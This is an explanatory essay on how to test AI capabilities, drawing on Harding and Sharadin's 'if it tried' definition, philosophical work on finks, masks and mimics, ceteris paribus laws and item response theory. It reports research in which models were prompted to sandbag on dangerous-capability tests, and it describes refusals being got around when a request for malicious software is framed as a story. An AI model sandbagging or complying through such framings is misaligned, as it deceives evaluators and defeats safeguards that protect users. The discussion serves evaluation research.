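Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces "+". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question fails the first condition, because it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24. Harding and Sharadin also consider a model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60. It might also answer 57, but its answer would probably change when "plus" replaced "+", so it fails the second condition. BERT's word-matching rule fails the first condition too, because swapping "judge" and "lawyer" in the conclusion changes the right answer but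 not the shared words.

The tester has to edit the finished prompt rather than generate a new one with the same rule. If the rule puts the correct sum into every instruction, changing an addend from 23 to 24 and applying the rule again will also change "output 57" to "output 58". The model will then reply 58 because the instruction says to, and it will appear to be adding.

A model can pass this test and still get the answer wrong. If it answers 56 to 23 + 34, changes its answer when the numbers change, and keeps the same answer when only the wording changes, it has attempted the problem and failed. The definition must include failed attempts, because if only correct answers counted as attempts, every attempt would succeed by definition.

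### The protocol, with numbers

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run the model on every query.
4. Check each output with a test for trying that was fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
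5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the queries that remain, conclude that it has the capability. If there is none, conclude that it does not.

Suppose a tester applies this to a new model, using 200 enciphered messages and two prompts, one plain and one with worked examples. To check whether the model is attempting the task, the tester alters some letters in each message, which should change the answer, and rewords the instruction, which should leave the answer the same. None of the discarded outputs is a correct answer.

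| | Plain prompt | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 200 | 200 |
| Attempts (outputs that pass the trying test) | 12 | 150 |
| Correct attempts | 11 | 141 |
| Success rate among attempts | 92% | 94% |
| Likely range for that rate (95% confidence) | 65% to 99% | 89% to 97% |
| Success rate over all 200 if the model had tried every message and failed on all those discarded | 5.5% | 70.5% |
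| Success rate over all 200 if it had tried every message and succeeded on all those discarded | 99.5% | 95.5% |

The two success rates are almost the same, but the one for the plain prompt is much weaker evidence. It rests on only twelve attempts, so luck could have changed it a lot. The more serious problem is that the messages the model attempted may not be typical. If it tried only the shortest ones, 11 out of 12 shows little more than that it can decode short messages. The last two rows of the table require no assumption about the discarded messages, and for the plain prompt they allow almost any success rate. With the worked examples, the tester still needs some reason to think that the 50 discarded messages weren't the hard ones, because the success rate could be as low as 70.5 per cent, which would miss a 90 per cent threshold.

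If the attempts under both prompts are typical, the worked examples mainly changed how often the model tried, not how well it did when it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples often have this effect because they show the model which task to attempt. They think that asking a model to reason step by step instead makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Counting only correct answers, which here would give 11 against 141, can't separate the two effects.

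Harding and Sharadin recognise that the number of discarded outputs matters. They advise caution about a model that tries on only a narrow range of queries, and suggest that testers might then also look at its internal states. But they don't say how many attempts are enough. Step 5 also allows a stronger negative conclusion than the definition does. The definition covers any set of background conditions, but the tester tries only several, so concluding that the model lacks the capability still depends on the detection assumption.

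### Failures that look like non-attempts

The protocol's biggest weakness is that it may discard failures that should count. A model that can't decode long messages might reply to all of them with the same stock phrase. The tester would discard these replies as non-attempts because they don't change with the message. If the model guessed instead, its answer might change when the tester reworded the instruction, and the tester would discard that too. Inability often produces the same rigid or erratic behaviour as not trying, so the protocol could give a very high success rate to a model that tries when the task is easy and gives up when it is hard.

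Fixing the test in advance, as step 4 requires, prevents testers from dismissing awkward failures after seeing them. It doesn't help if the test's own rules mostly discard outputs from hard messages. Testers can check for this by reporting how many outputs they discarded and whether those came mostly from longer or harder messages. If they did, the evidence supports a claim about easy messages only.

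The two-part test can also count something as an attempt when it isn't one. A model that multiplied 23 by 34 instead of adding them, or one that deliberately gave a sum one too high, would change its answer when the numbers changed and keep it when only the wording changed. The test would count both as failed attempts at addition, and in the second case the tester could wrongly conclude that the model can't add. Harding and Sharadin's underlying principle is stricter than the test because it requires that addition explain the output better than the alternatives do. To apply it, a tester has to think of the alternatives and find inputs on which they differ. For example, changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 keeps the sum the same but changes the product.

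No list of such inputs can be complete, and Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour never fully determines the best explanation of an output. Two capabilities might produce the same behaviour in every condition a tester could create. Harding and Sharadin suspect this is true of genuine understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. An anonymous referee pointed out that the inner workings of models are relatively opaque, so testers can't rely on assumptions that are reasonable when they test people. The referees also asked how much a tester has to reword a question to be sure the model isn't reciting a memorised answer. Harding and Sharadin reply that the behavioural test is only one way to apply their definition, and that testers may sometimes have to examine and alter a model's internal representations instead.

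They give the same reply about tasks that seem to allow no irrelevant change. In translation, almost any change to the original sentence can change the best translation, so it is hard to say when the output should stay the same. This difficulty is real but less general than they suggest. They define a change as irrelevant if it alters the prompt but not the query, so a tester can reword the instruction to translate without changing the sentence. That would detect a model whose output depends on how the request is phrased, though it wouldn't show whether the model was responding to the sentence's meaning or only to its surface wording.

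A model that never tries is a problem for Harding and Sharadin's definition. They imagine training after which no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, in which case their definition implies that it has kept the ability, even though it seems natural to say that the training removed it. In the protocol, such a model would make 0 attempts out of 200, so there would be no success rate to calculate.

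Philosophers have raised the same objection to conditional accounts of human abilities. Someone terrified of spiders might succeed in picking one up if they tried, yet be unable to bring themselves to try. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt an existing amendment, which says that the person has the ability only if an action is available to them that would normally lead to picking up the spider if they tried it. They propose measuring how available an action is to a language model by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. This makes availability a matter of degree, and they don't say how low the probability can fall before the model no longer has the ability.

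## When the test creates, blocks or imitates the capability

Harding and Sharadin define a capability by what a model would do if it tried. Philosophers once defined dispositions in general in this "would … if" form, but many gave up the simplest version after a series of counterexamples. Those counterexamples, which involve wires, glasses and plastic dishes, also show how a capability test can mislead.

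### The simple conditional analysis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. O. Quine among those who endorsed the simple conditional analysis:

*A thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case.*

C is the stimulus and M is the manifestation. A glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. For the cipher, C could be "a tester gives the model the plain prompt" and M "the model decodes at least 90% of messages".

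Like Carnap's reduction sentence, this definition combines the prior-presence and detection assumptions, so it can fail in two ways. A thing may lack the disposition but pass the test (a false positive), or have the disposition but fail the test (a false negative).

Some counterexamples are ordinary. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, imagines a glass that has a 90 per cent chance of breaking when something hits it. He argues that the glass is fragile even though we can't say it would break if hit, because it might survive. The same goes for a fragile glass with one small strong spot, since the blow might land there. Similarly, chance or an unlucky wording can make a language model fail at a task it usually manages. Setting a success rate over many messages accounts for chance, and trying several wordings accounts for unlucky ones, but neither helps when the test itself interferes.

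### Finks: the test changes the thing tested

C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample to the simple analysis in 1994. A machine called an electro-fink monitors a dead wire. When a conductor touches the wire, the machine instantly makes it live and keeps it live for as long as the contact lasts. The wire would conduct electricity if a conductor touched it, so on the simple analysis it is live even before contact, when it is in fact dead. Martin also described a reverse cycle, in which the machine makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact, so the wire would not conduct if touched even though it is live. David Lewis remarks in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that a sensitive circuit breaker does much the same.

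Fine-tuning that teaches a skill resembles the electro-fink. If the model in the cipher example had no grasp of the cipher until it learned it from the 1,000 solved messages, then it could not decode before fine-tuning, even though it was already true that it would reach 97 if a tester fine-tuned it. Elicitation training that damages a skill the model already had resembles the electro-fink's reverse cycle.

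One objection to this comparison is that, for Harding and Sharadin, fine-tuning produces a second model rather than changing the first. The original weights still exist, so the tester has picked up a different wire rather than made a dead one live. That is true, but either way the assumption that the capability was present before the test fails. The difference also helps the tester, who can run the original and fine-tuned weights side by side, whereas nobody can examine Martin's wire untouched while a conductor is touching it.

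Lewis also describes two less obvious cases, both with counterparts in fine-tuning. In one, a glass has a property that makes it fragile, but a blow would instantly replace that property with another that would also make it break. The glass is fragile and would break if struck, but its breaking would not be a manifestation of its earlier fragility. Similarly, fine-tuning might replace a model's clumsy decoding method with a better one. The model would have been able to decode before fine-tuning, but the score of 97 would not come from that earlier skill.

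In the other case, the glass has only part of what would make it break, and the blow supplies the rest. Lewis thinks such a glass isn't fragile before the blow. A model might be in this position if it knows which letters are common in English and how this type of cipher works, but can't combine the two until it has trained on solved messages. People could easily disagree about whether training "unlocked" the skill, because the model already had some of the knowledge it needed but couldn't yet use it to solve the cipher. Any measure meant to separate revealing a skill from teaching it has to deal with these partial cases.

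### Masks: something blocks the result

In other counterexamples, the object keeps its disposition but doesn't show it. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a fragile glass inside protective packing, which wouldn't break if struck. Similarly, a poison doesn't kill a person who takes the antidote in time. Philosophers call the packing and the antidote masks. Unlike the electro-fink, the packing doesn't change the glass's structure.

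In *AI Sandbagging*, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two older models, to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on tests of harmless ones. The models kept whatever abilities they had, and a tester could reveal them by removing the prompt.

Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* (2017) contrasts masks that halt a process after it has begun, such as an antidote, with masks that stop it from beginning, such as bubble wrap. A filter on a model's outputs resembles the antidote, because it withholds a harmful reply that the model has already written. A filter on inputs resembles the bubble wrap, because it stops the request from reaching the model. A tester who can read the product's internal logs may therefore find direct evidence of the capability if the product filters outputs, but not if it filters inputs.

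A mask doesn't have to work every time. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn considers bubble wrap that lowers a dropped glass's chance of breaking from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. Turyn argues that the wrap masks the glass's fragility even when the glass breaks, since otherwise nobody could tell before the drop whether there was a mask. A model that gives a good answer to one forbidden request in ten may therefore have the full ability, hidden by a mask that sometimes fails.

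Refusal training is harder to classify. The trained weights stay the same during a test, as the glass does inside its packing. But the packing is outside the glass, while whatever makes the model refuse is in its weights. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing it masks. Sungho Choi argues that it cannot, and that an object whose own properties would prevent a response doesn't have the disposition to respond that way. Simon Kittle's *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (2015) reports Choi's reasoning that if internal masks were possible, we would have to say that aluminium is disposed to rust but its oxide layer masks this, and that healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky but their ability to fly masks it. Handfield's *Unfinkable dispositions* (2008) takes a similar view. On this view, refusal training that works removes the disposition to comply.

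Randolph Clarke disagrees, and gives an example from a childhood game of American football. He broke free of the defenders, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He thinks he could have scored, but his own tendency to drop the ball stopped him. Ashwell's *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010) also argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones.

Kittle thinks both sides can be right about their own examples if they specify the circumstances and how often the response has to occur. A bird is probably disposed to fall in a vacuum, or at a height of 10 to 20 kilometres. But it can't be strongly disposed both to fly and to fall in the same circumstances, because if it flies in 90 per cent of cases, it can fall in at most 10 per cent. Weaker dispositions can coexist, so a boy might count as able to score if he does so on 30 per cent of his runs, and as liable to drop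 the ball if he does that on 20 per cent.

This approach helps answer whether refusal training removes a capability or only blocks it. Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 plain requests for malicious software but reliably writes it when the request is part of a story. The model has lost the disposition to write the software when asked plainly but kept the disposition to write it as part of a story. Because a capability requires reliable success under only some conditions, the model still has it. Evidence that certain prompts get around refusals suggests that such cases are common. A model that refuses under every prompt anyone has tried but complies after a little more training is harder to classify. The extra training may have removed the refusal or retaught the skill, and the philosophical debate doesn't settle which.

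### Mimics: something else produces the result

Lewis takes his example of a mimic from Daniel Nolan. When something strikes a styrofoam dish, the dish makes a distinctive sound. The Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore end up broken if something struck it, but it isn't fragile.

A prompt that contains the answer, like the instruction to output 57, also mimics the capability. The model contributes little more to the correct sum than the dish contributed to its own breaking by making a noise. A web search that returns the decoded message would mimic the capability too.

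Whether something counts as a mimic depends on how the claim describes success. Lewis suggests that "fragile" implies breaking through a certain direct and standard process, which the dish doesn't undergo. But "lethal" doesn't imply a direct process, since we call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections. Claims about models differ in the same way. "The model can add" is partly about how the model gets the answer, so copying doesn't count. "The model can give a novice usable instructions for making a weapon" is about the outcome, so reciting the instructions from training data counts as much as working them out.

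Unlike a fink, a mimic doesn't give the model a new skill. If the tester removes the answer from the prompt, the model can do no more than before, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps what it learned. Worked examples are harder to classify. They don't interfere if they only make the task clear, but if they give the model a method it lacked, they resemble the electro-fink, which keeps the wire live only during contact.

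### What each repair would require of a tester

Lewis repaired the analysis by adding the causal basis, the internal property that combines with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. In slightly simplified form, he holds that a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to M. B must also include everything the thing's own properties contribute to that cause, which rules out the glass that had only part of what it needed. The dead wire has no such property before a conductor touches it, whereas the live wire on the reverse cycle does and would conduct if it kept that property.

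In practice, a tester can meet Lewis's condition by freezing the weights and counting only what the frozen model does. This is stricter than the condition itself, which requires only that the basis of the disposition being tested stay the same. But testers rarely know which weights that basis depends on, so freezing all of them is safer. Lewis considered holding all of a thing's intrinsic properties fixed and rejected it, because a glass that couldn't bend or vibrate would never break. Freezing the weights avoids this problem because the network's internal calculations can still vary with the prompt.

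The main objection to Lewis's repair is that it handles finks but not masks. The packed glass keeps its structure but doesn't break, just as a sandbagging model keeps its weights but fails. Lewis answered by describing the stimulus more carefully. For example, a poison is something that kills if taken *without its antidote*.

Choi (2006) and Lars Gundersen (2002) argue that careful description is all that the simple analysis needs. In their view, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. It is disposed to break when struck without the packing, and it would do so. They treat finks and mimics in the same way. A tester who follows them would replace one vague claim with two precise ones:

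- The model decodes messages when a user asks through the product.
- The model decodes messages when the filters are off, nothing tells it to underperform and the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

These claims are compatible, and a tester can check each one. Harding and Sharadin's "if it tried" is the same kind of condition, because it excludes all failures caused by refusal or sandbagging.

The list of exclusions is hard to complete. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that Choi can't complete it without relying on the concept of fragility, which would make the definition circular. It similarly objects that Gundersen appeals to "standard" conditions without specifying them. Turyn adds that if the laws of nature involve chance, even a complete description of the conditions might not determine whether the glass breaks. A tester who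 responds to each failure by adding another exclusion has the same problem as Choi.

Manley and Wasserman's *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008) argues that conditional analyses would face other problems even without finks and masks. One is the Achilles' heel. In Kroll's version, a concrete block shatters only if a hammer hits exactly the right spot with exactly the right force, so we wouldn't call it disposed to shatter when struck. But suppose that, by chance, any blow in the next two seconds would meet both conditions. For those two seconds, it is true that the block would shatter if struck. Similarly, a tester who tries only one prompt may happen to choose the one odd wording that works.

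Manley and Wasserman propose instead that a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds. A single case then matters less, and dispositions can come in degrees. A tester would run the model under a wide range of conditions and report the share in which it succeeded, not just the best result. A model that decodes the messages under 140 of 200 prompts would be more disposed to decode them than one that does so under 6.

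But there are infinitely many possible cases and no agreed way to weight them, so a set of 200 test prompts could give almost any share, depending on who chose them. Kroll also offers a counterexample. A computer's processor is disposed to overheat when it runs many demanding processes, which is why the computer has fans. Because competent engineers always add cooling, the processor overheats in very few such cases. Likewise, if developers always put a dangerous capability behind refusal training and filters, it will appear in very few cases, even though it is the reason for the safeguards. A low share also gives little reassurance if an attacker can search for the weak spot, as someone with a hammer and plenty of time could do with the concrete block.

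Barbara Vetter goes further and drops the stimulus from the definition of a disposition. Striking, twisting and shaking can all break a fragile thing, and she sees no reason to treat any one of them as the real test. She thinks "can break" describes the disposition better than "would break if", and that a thing is disposed to break if it breaks in a large enough proportion of the relevant cases. This view suits language models, since no single prompt is the definitive test of whether a model can decode a cipher. A tester who adopted it would search across prompts, tools and sampling methods. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Vetter's view inherits many of the disadvantages of Manley and Wasserman's, and the problem of counting cases is one of them. Without the required proportion, "can decode" would again be a claim that no set of failures could refute.

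### Identical weights behind different filters

Lewis assumed that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two exact duplicates subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. He imagined a sorcerer who would cast a spell to toughen one fragile glass the moment anything struck it. The glass is identical to others from the same production line, so Lewis concluded it is as fragile as they are.

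If dispositions are intrinsic, two copies of the same weights have the same capabilities, even if one is behind a strict filter and the other is on a researcher's own computer. A thief who stole the filtered copy's weights without the filter would have exactly what the researcher has. But the weights and filter together can lack a capability that the weights have. Turyn treats bubble wrap in the same way: a glass inside the wrap has a masked disposition to break, but the glass and wrap together have no such disposition.

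Lewis's principle also applies to tools. He describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother. Lewis attributes the disposition that protects Willie to the brother. Similarly, if a model gets sums right only by sending them to a calculator, the ability to add belongs to the calculator, or perhaps to the model and calculator together, but not to the weights.

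Not everyone accepts that dispositions are intrinsic. Hájek points out that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light, while an identical match in a vacuum is not. He calls the sorcerer's glass fragile but denies that it is disposed to break when struck. He suggests including the environment in the stimulus, or attributing the disposition to the object and its environment together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Sydney Shoemaker, in which a key loses its disposition to open his front door when someone replaces the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed.

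Some claims about what a model can do depend on its environment as well as its weights. "The model can get past this company's monitoring system" may become false when the company improves the system, even though the weights are the same. A tester should specify the environment in such a claim and test again whenever it changes. "The model can decode this cipher" depends less on the environment, because the task stays the same wherever the weights are running. Identical copies given the same prompt and sampling method will therefore do equally well at it, apart from chance.

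### Symptoms and controls

A single test can involve more than one kind of interference. Turyn imagines a novice sorcerer who casts a spell to protect a glass but doesn't trust it, so he wraps the glass as well. When he drops the glass, the spell works, so both a mask (the wrapping) and a fink (the spell) protect it. Fine-tuning a model that may be sandbagging carries a similar risk, because the training might remove a mask (the sandbagging) but also act as a fink by teaching the skill.

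Behaviour alone may not show how a test has interfered with the result. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), the same compliant response could come from a stable value, a reaction to signs of testing, a refusal mechanism or a deceptive strategy. The tester therefore needs a control, a second test whose result should differ depending on which explanation is right.

For dangerous skills, Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing models on harmless tasks that make similar demands and extrapolating from the results, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is finding harmless tasks that are similar enough. If a model does much worse on the dangerous task than on a closely matched harmless one, a mask is a likely explanation, though the model may instead lack some specialised knowledge. Researchers can check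 how well these comparisons work by trying them on models with deliberately locked skills.

| Interference | Symptom | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Fink: training teaches the skill | The model fails before fine-tuning and succeeds after it | Give the same training to a similar model known to lack the skill. If that model also succeeds, the training may have taught it |
| Reverse fink: training damages the skill | Scores fall after training that was meant to raise them | Return to the saved original weights and test them with prompts alone |
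| External mask: a filter or hidden instruction | The product refuses or fails, sometimes with a stock message | Run the same weights without the filter or instruction |
| Internal mask: refusal training or sandbagging | The model does much worse on sensitive tasks than on harmless ones of similar difficulty | Keep the task the same and change the framing or the signs of testing |
| Mimic: the prompt, a tool or memorised text supplies the answer | The model succeeds only with the aid, or only on familiar questions | Change the question but not the aid, remove the tool, or use newly written questions |

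## Avoiding circular reasoning about test conditions

Each of these controls compares a test with one in which nothing interferes, so the tester needs a way to recognise interference. It is tempting to count anything that keeps the model from succeeding, but then no failure could ever count against the capability. That is one of three ways to argue in a circle about the cipher:

- A tester infers from the 62 correct answers that the model can decode the cipher, then explains the 62 by saying that it can decode the cipher.
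- A tester says that the model will decode the cipher "if properly elicited", and counts elicitation as proper only when it works.
- A tester calls a message hard because models fail to decode it, and calls a model able because it decodes the hard messages.

### Explaining success by the ability to succeed

In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* reviews philosophers' objections to this answer. If having the virtue just means reliably causing sleep, the student has repeated the question, and if the virtue is something more, he hasn't said what it is. Either way, he hasn't explained how opium works. John Locke objected in the same way to explaining digestion by a digestive faculty, which he thought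 came down to "something that is able to digest".

Taylor also gives reasons to take the student's answer more seriously. It directs attention to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. It works even better as an explanation of a difference: Laura fell asleep before Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah hadn't. Similarly, suppose two models get the same prompt, and the first decodes 62 messages while the second decodes 3. Saying that only the first has the ability attributes the difference to the models' weights. This claim has content because it could be wrong, for example if the scoring program couldn't read the second model's answers.

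A disposition explains more if we know its causal basis. In opium, the basis is that alkaloids such as morphine resemble some of the body's own peptides and bind to receptors in the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that the basis then causes the whole effect and the disposition causes none of it. But *The role of dispositions in explanations* argues that we would lose some explanations if we stopped talking about dispositions. One reason to agree is that the same disposition can have different bases. Some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure, others because of weak bonds between molecules. Two models might likewise decode the cipher by different internal methods, and we describe what they have in common when we say that both can decode it.

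A tester can claim that a model has a capability without knowing its basis. Voudouris and colleagues argue that it is enough to find evidence of a causal relationship, as when someone keeps the glass the same and varies the force of the blow. But the claim must predict cases that the tester didn't use to infer it. For example, "The model can decode this cipher when given worked examples" goes beyond the original score by predicting similar success on new messages, including recipes if the original ones were news reports. If the model had memorised the original messages, it would fail on the new ones.

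Whether that is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Taylor suggests that the student's answer seems so poor partly because doctors usually want a mechanism they can act on. A developer who wants to remove a skill from a model also wants such a mechanism, but one who only wants to know what users will be able to do with the model may not need it.

### When "properly elicited" becomes an excuse

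Philosophers of science have long argued about the clause "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes a dilemma in which such laws risk being either false or trivial. "If demand rises and supply stays constant, the price rises" is false, since a government can prevent the rise by regulation. Adding "unless something interferes" seems to fix this, but the law may then mean only that the price rises unless it doesn't. "The model decodes the cipher if properly elicited" has the same problem.

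The clause is harmless if it stands for a list of conditions the tester could write out, such as "with the filters off and up to 2,000 tokens for the reply". But often nobody can complete the list. The encyclopedia's example is "birds can fly", where the list would have to rule out endless things that might stop a bird from flying.

A theory can sometimes make it unnecessary to list every possible interference. *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (Earman and Roberts, 1999) discusses Hempel's example of predicting two bodies' motion from their gravitational attraction alone. The prediction assumes that no magnetism, friction, radiation pressure or other influence pushes either body. Newton's second law concerns the total force, so it is enough to assume that the total force on each body equals the gravitational pull of the other. Testers of AI models have no comparable theory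 that adds up everything that could hide a skill, so they have to name the obstacles one by one.

Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, argues that an open-ended clause can still have content. Suppose Jones says he can run a four-minute mile unless the track is muddy or he has hurt his leg, "or something like that". If he then fails on a good track and in good health, and blames the race being on the third Sunday in March, he no longer means anything definite by his clause, because the date is nothing like mud or an injury. For Lange, the clause has content if people can give reasons for counting something as a disturbance without first knowing the result. In the cipher test, a prompt that arrived with half its letters garbled would plainly count. Not telling the model that it is a world-famous codebreaker is more like the date of Jones's race, unless the tester has evidence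 that such flattery matters.

Earman and Roberts worry that a scientific community could quietly change what it counts as interference to fit new results, so they want scientists to state the content of a law before testing it. Lange replies that explicit wording is no guarantee either, because scientists can misapply even a precise term. He is right, but his own solution relies on a shared sense of which factors are alike, and people who test language models don't yet have much of one. Two of them could easily disagree about whether a missing line of encouragement is like a garbled prompt. If testers list what counts as interference before the test, critics can at least hold them to the list.

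Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a different safeguard, under which anyone who uses the clause commits to explaining every exception by a factor for which there is independent evidence. If a tester says that the model failed because its reply was cut off, there should be evidence besides the failure itself, such as a log showing that the reply reached the length limit.

Earman and Roberts showed that this safeguard isn't enough. Take the supposed law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. Whenever a sphere doesn't conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and there is independent evidence for that structure because it also explains other facts, such as how the sphere responds to heat. The law passes the test even though being spherical has nothing to do with conducting. The same mistake is easy to make with models. "It failed because its training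 data contained nothing like this cipher" may be true and independently checkable, but it explains why the model lacks the skill, not what kept it from showing a skill it has. A valid excuse has to identify an obstacle that the tester could remove, and the model should succeed once it is removed. If the tester raises the length limit and the model still fails, the limit doesn't excuse the failure.

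| Claim about the cipher | What a failure shows |
|---|---|
| The model decodes it if properly elicited, where "properly" means "successfully" | Nothing, because any failure proves that the elicitation was improper |
| The model decodes it unless the reply is cut off, the prompt is garbled, or something like that | The claim is in trouble, unless there is separate evidence of such a fault and correcting it brings success |
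| The model decodes it with the filters off, 20 solved messages in the prompt and room for 2,000 tokens of reply | The claim is false, if those conditions held and the scoring was sound |

Harding and Sharadin's condition "if it tried" could become an excuse in the same way, so it matters that their protocol fixes the test for trying in advance.

### Difficulty that comes only from failure

A benchmark average doesn't account for why some questions are harder than others. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including marked glass tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five of the eight respond, the tea scores 62.5. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score depends on which indicators happened to be available.

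Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing, tries to do better by estimating a difficulty for each question and an ability for each test-taker. The simplest version, the Rasch model, has one number for each:

*P*(success) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and falls to 27 per cent if ability is one unit lower. The tester gives a program a table of which models answered which questions correctly, and the program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the table.

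Voudouris and colleagues object that both numbers then come from the same successes and failures. A high b means only that many models failed the question, and a low θ means only that the model failed questions that others tended to answer correctly, so neither number explains the results. Two messages could have the same b although one is long and the other uses an unusual alphabet, and nobody could use b to work out how to write a third message that is equally hard. The method also can't estimate the difficulty of a task that nobody can safely give to a model, or whose answers nobody can check.

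They also object that the estimates change when the tester adds or removes other models, whereas a model's capability can't depend on which others took the test. The Rasch formula partly answers this objection. It implies that the odds of success are exp(θ − b), so the ratio of the odds for two messages A and B is exp(θ − b_A) / exp(θ − b_B) = exp(b_B − b_A). The ability θ cancels out, so if the formula is correct, the difference in difficulty between two messages is the same for weak and strong models. But the formula is correct only if the same things are hard for all the models. If some do worse on long messages and others on unusual alphabets, the estimated difficulties will depend on how many of each kind of model the tester includes.

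They criticize item response theory when it lacks a theory of the task, but they accept versions that tie difficulty to something known in advance. For example, psychologists studying human working memory can predict that a list will be harder to recall if the distracting items are the list items in a different order. They also mention the linear logistic test model, an extension that calculates a question's difficulty from its features and so can apply to new questions.

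### A curve instead of a score

Voudouris and colleagues want to measure a capability as a disposition, which they write as p(v | π, θ). This is the probability of a behaviour v, given the conditions π and the system's own properties θ. (In the Rasch model θ was a single number, but here it can stand for many properties.) For the cipher, v is a correct decoding, and π could include the length of the message and the number of solved messages in the prompt. The tester keeps the system the same and changes π. The measurement is the resulting curve rather than any single score. They set out four steps:

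1. Define the subject, such as the weights alone or the whole product.
2. Propose which features of the situation affect the behaviour.
3. Decide how to measure those features, independently of how the system performs and before testing it.
4. Vary the features systematically, with repeated runs, and estimate how the probability of the behaviour changes.

A curve is useful because it can predict results for messages that no model has tried. Suppose a model decodes 88 per cent of 50-letter messages and 73 per cent of 100-letter ones. In the Rasch formula, these rates mean that ability is two units above difficulty at 50 letters and one unit above it at 100. If every further 50 letters adds one unit of difficulty, the model should decode 50 per cent of 150-letter messages and 27 per cent of 200-letter ones. If a tester then finds 70 per cent at 200 letters, the hypothesis about length was wrong.

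Voudouris and colleagues illustrate their approach with two experimental designs, one for arithmetic and one for honesty, but present no data. For arithmetic, v is a correct final answer to a multi-step problem, and π consists of the number of steps, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying. They suggest that success might drop sharply beyond a certain number of steps but decline gradually as the numbers get longer. A tester who wanted a single figure could report the largest number of steps at which the system still usually succeeds.

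To test honesty, they propose varying how far the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. They think a system can be too honest as well as too dishonest, so the curve might not rise or fall steadily. But they propose to record whether the system gives forbidden procedural advice. A system could give such advice with complete honesty, so this experiment would measure willingness to break rules rather than honesty. Choosing the conditions carefully therefore doesn't ensure that the recorded behaviour reflects the disposition being tested.

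### Can testers choose the conditions before seeing any results?

The requirement to define conditions independently of performance is too strict if taken literally. People think to count the digits in a sum because they have seen people and models get long sums wrong. Voudouris and colleagues expect the first hypotheses to be partly wrong, and point out that early thermometer makers relied on mistaken theories of heat and improved them by testing.

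The cipher example shows why testers need to see some results. A longer message may be harder to decode because there are more letters to get right, or easier because it provides more clues when the model has to work out the key from the message itself. A tester could reasonably guess either way. Anyone can count the letters without knowing whether the model succeeded, so using past performance to choose conditions isn't circular as long as the tester checks the guess on results that weren't used to form it.

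There is some evidence that difficulty can be measured from the task itself. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites research by Zhou and colleagues in which such measures tracked how well models did on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. The results followed the same S-shaped curve as the Rasch formula. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) sets the difficulty of number or letter sequences by Kt, which combines the length of a program that generates the sequence with the time it takes to run. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success as Kt increases. Fitting such a curve is therefore not circular when difficulty is measured from the task instead of from the models' failures.

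For tasks with no obvious quantity to count, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that language models can now rate a question's difficulty cheaply by applying a written scale, which removes the need for a large group of test-takers. The reasoning could become circular again, though, if the model rates a question as hard because it can't answer it, or because its training data included reports that models usually fail such questions. Testers can check for this by testing whether the ratings predict the results of a model from a different family.

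Defenders of latent-variable models, which infer an unobserved quantity such as ability from test results, have several replies. *Position* argues that even a simple average relies on an assumption, since it treats every question as equally informative. It regards item response theory as one explicit theory of capability among several, none strictly better than the rest. Item response theory can also produce good estimates from fewer questions. And if ability estimates from one half of a test predict results on the other half, they do more than restate the data they came from. Voudouris and colleagues accept that such models are predictive and useful for comparing systems. The circularity is harmless when ranking models, but it is a problem when the tester uses b to explain why a model failed or wants to predict results on messages that no model has tried.

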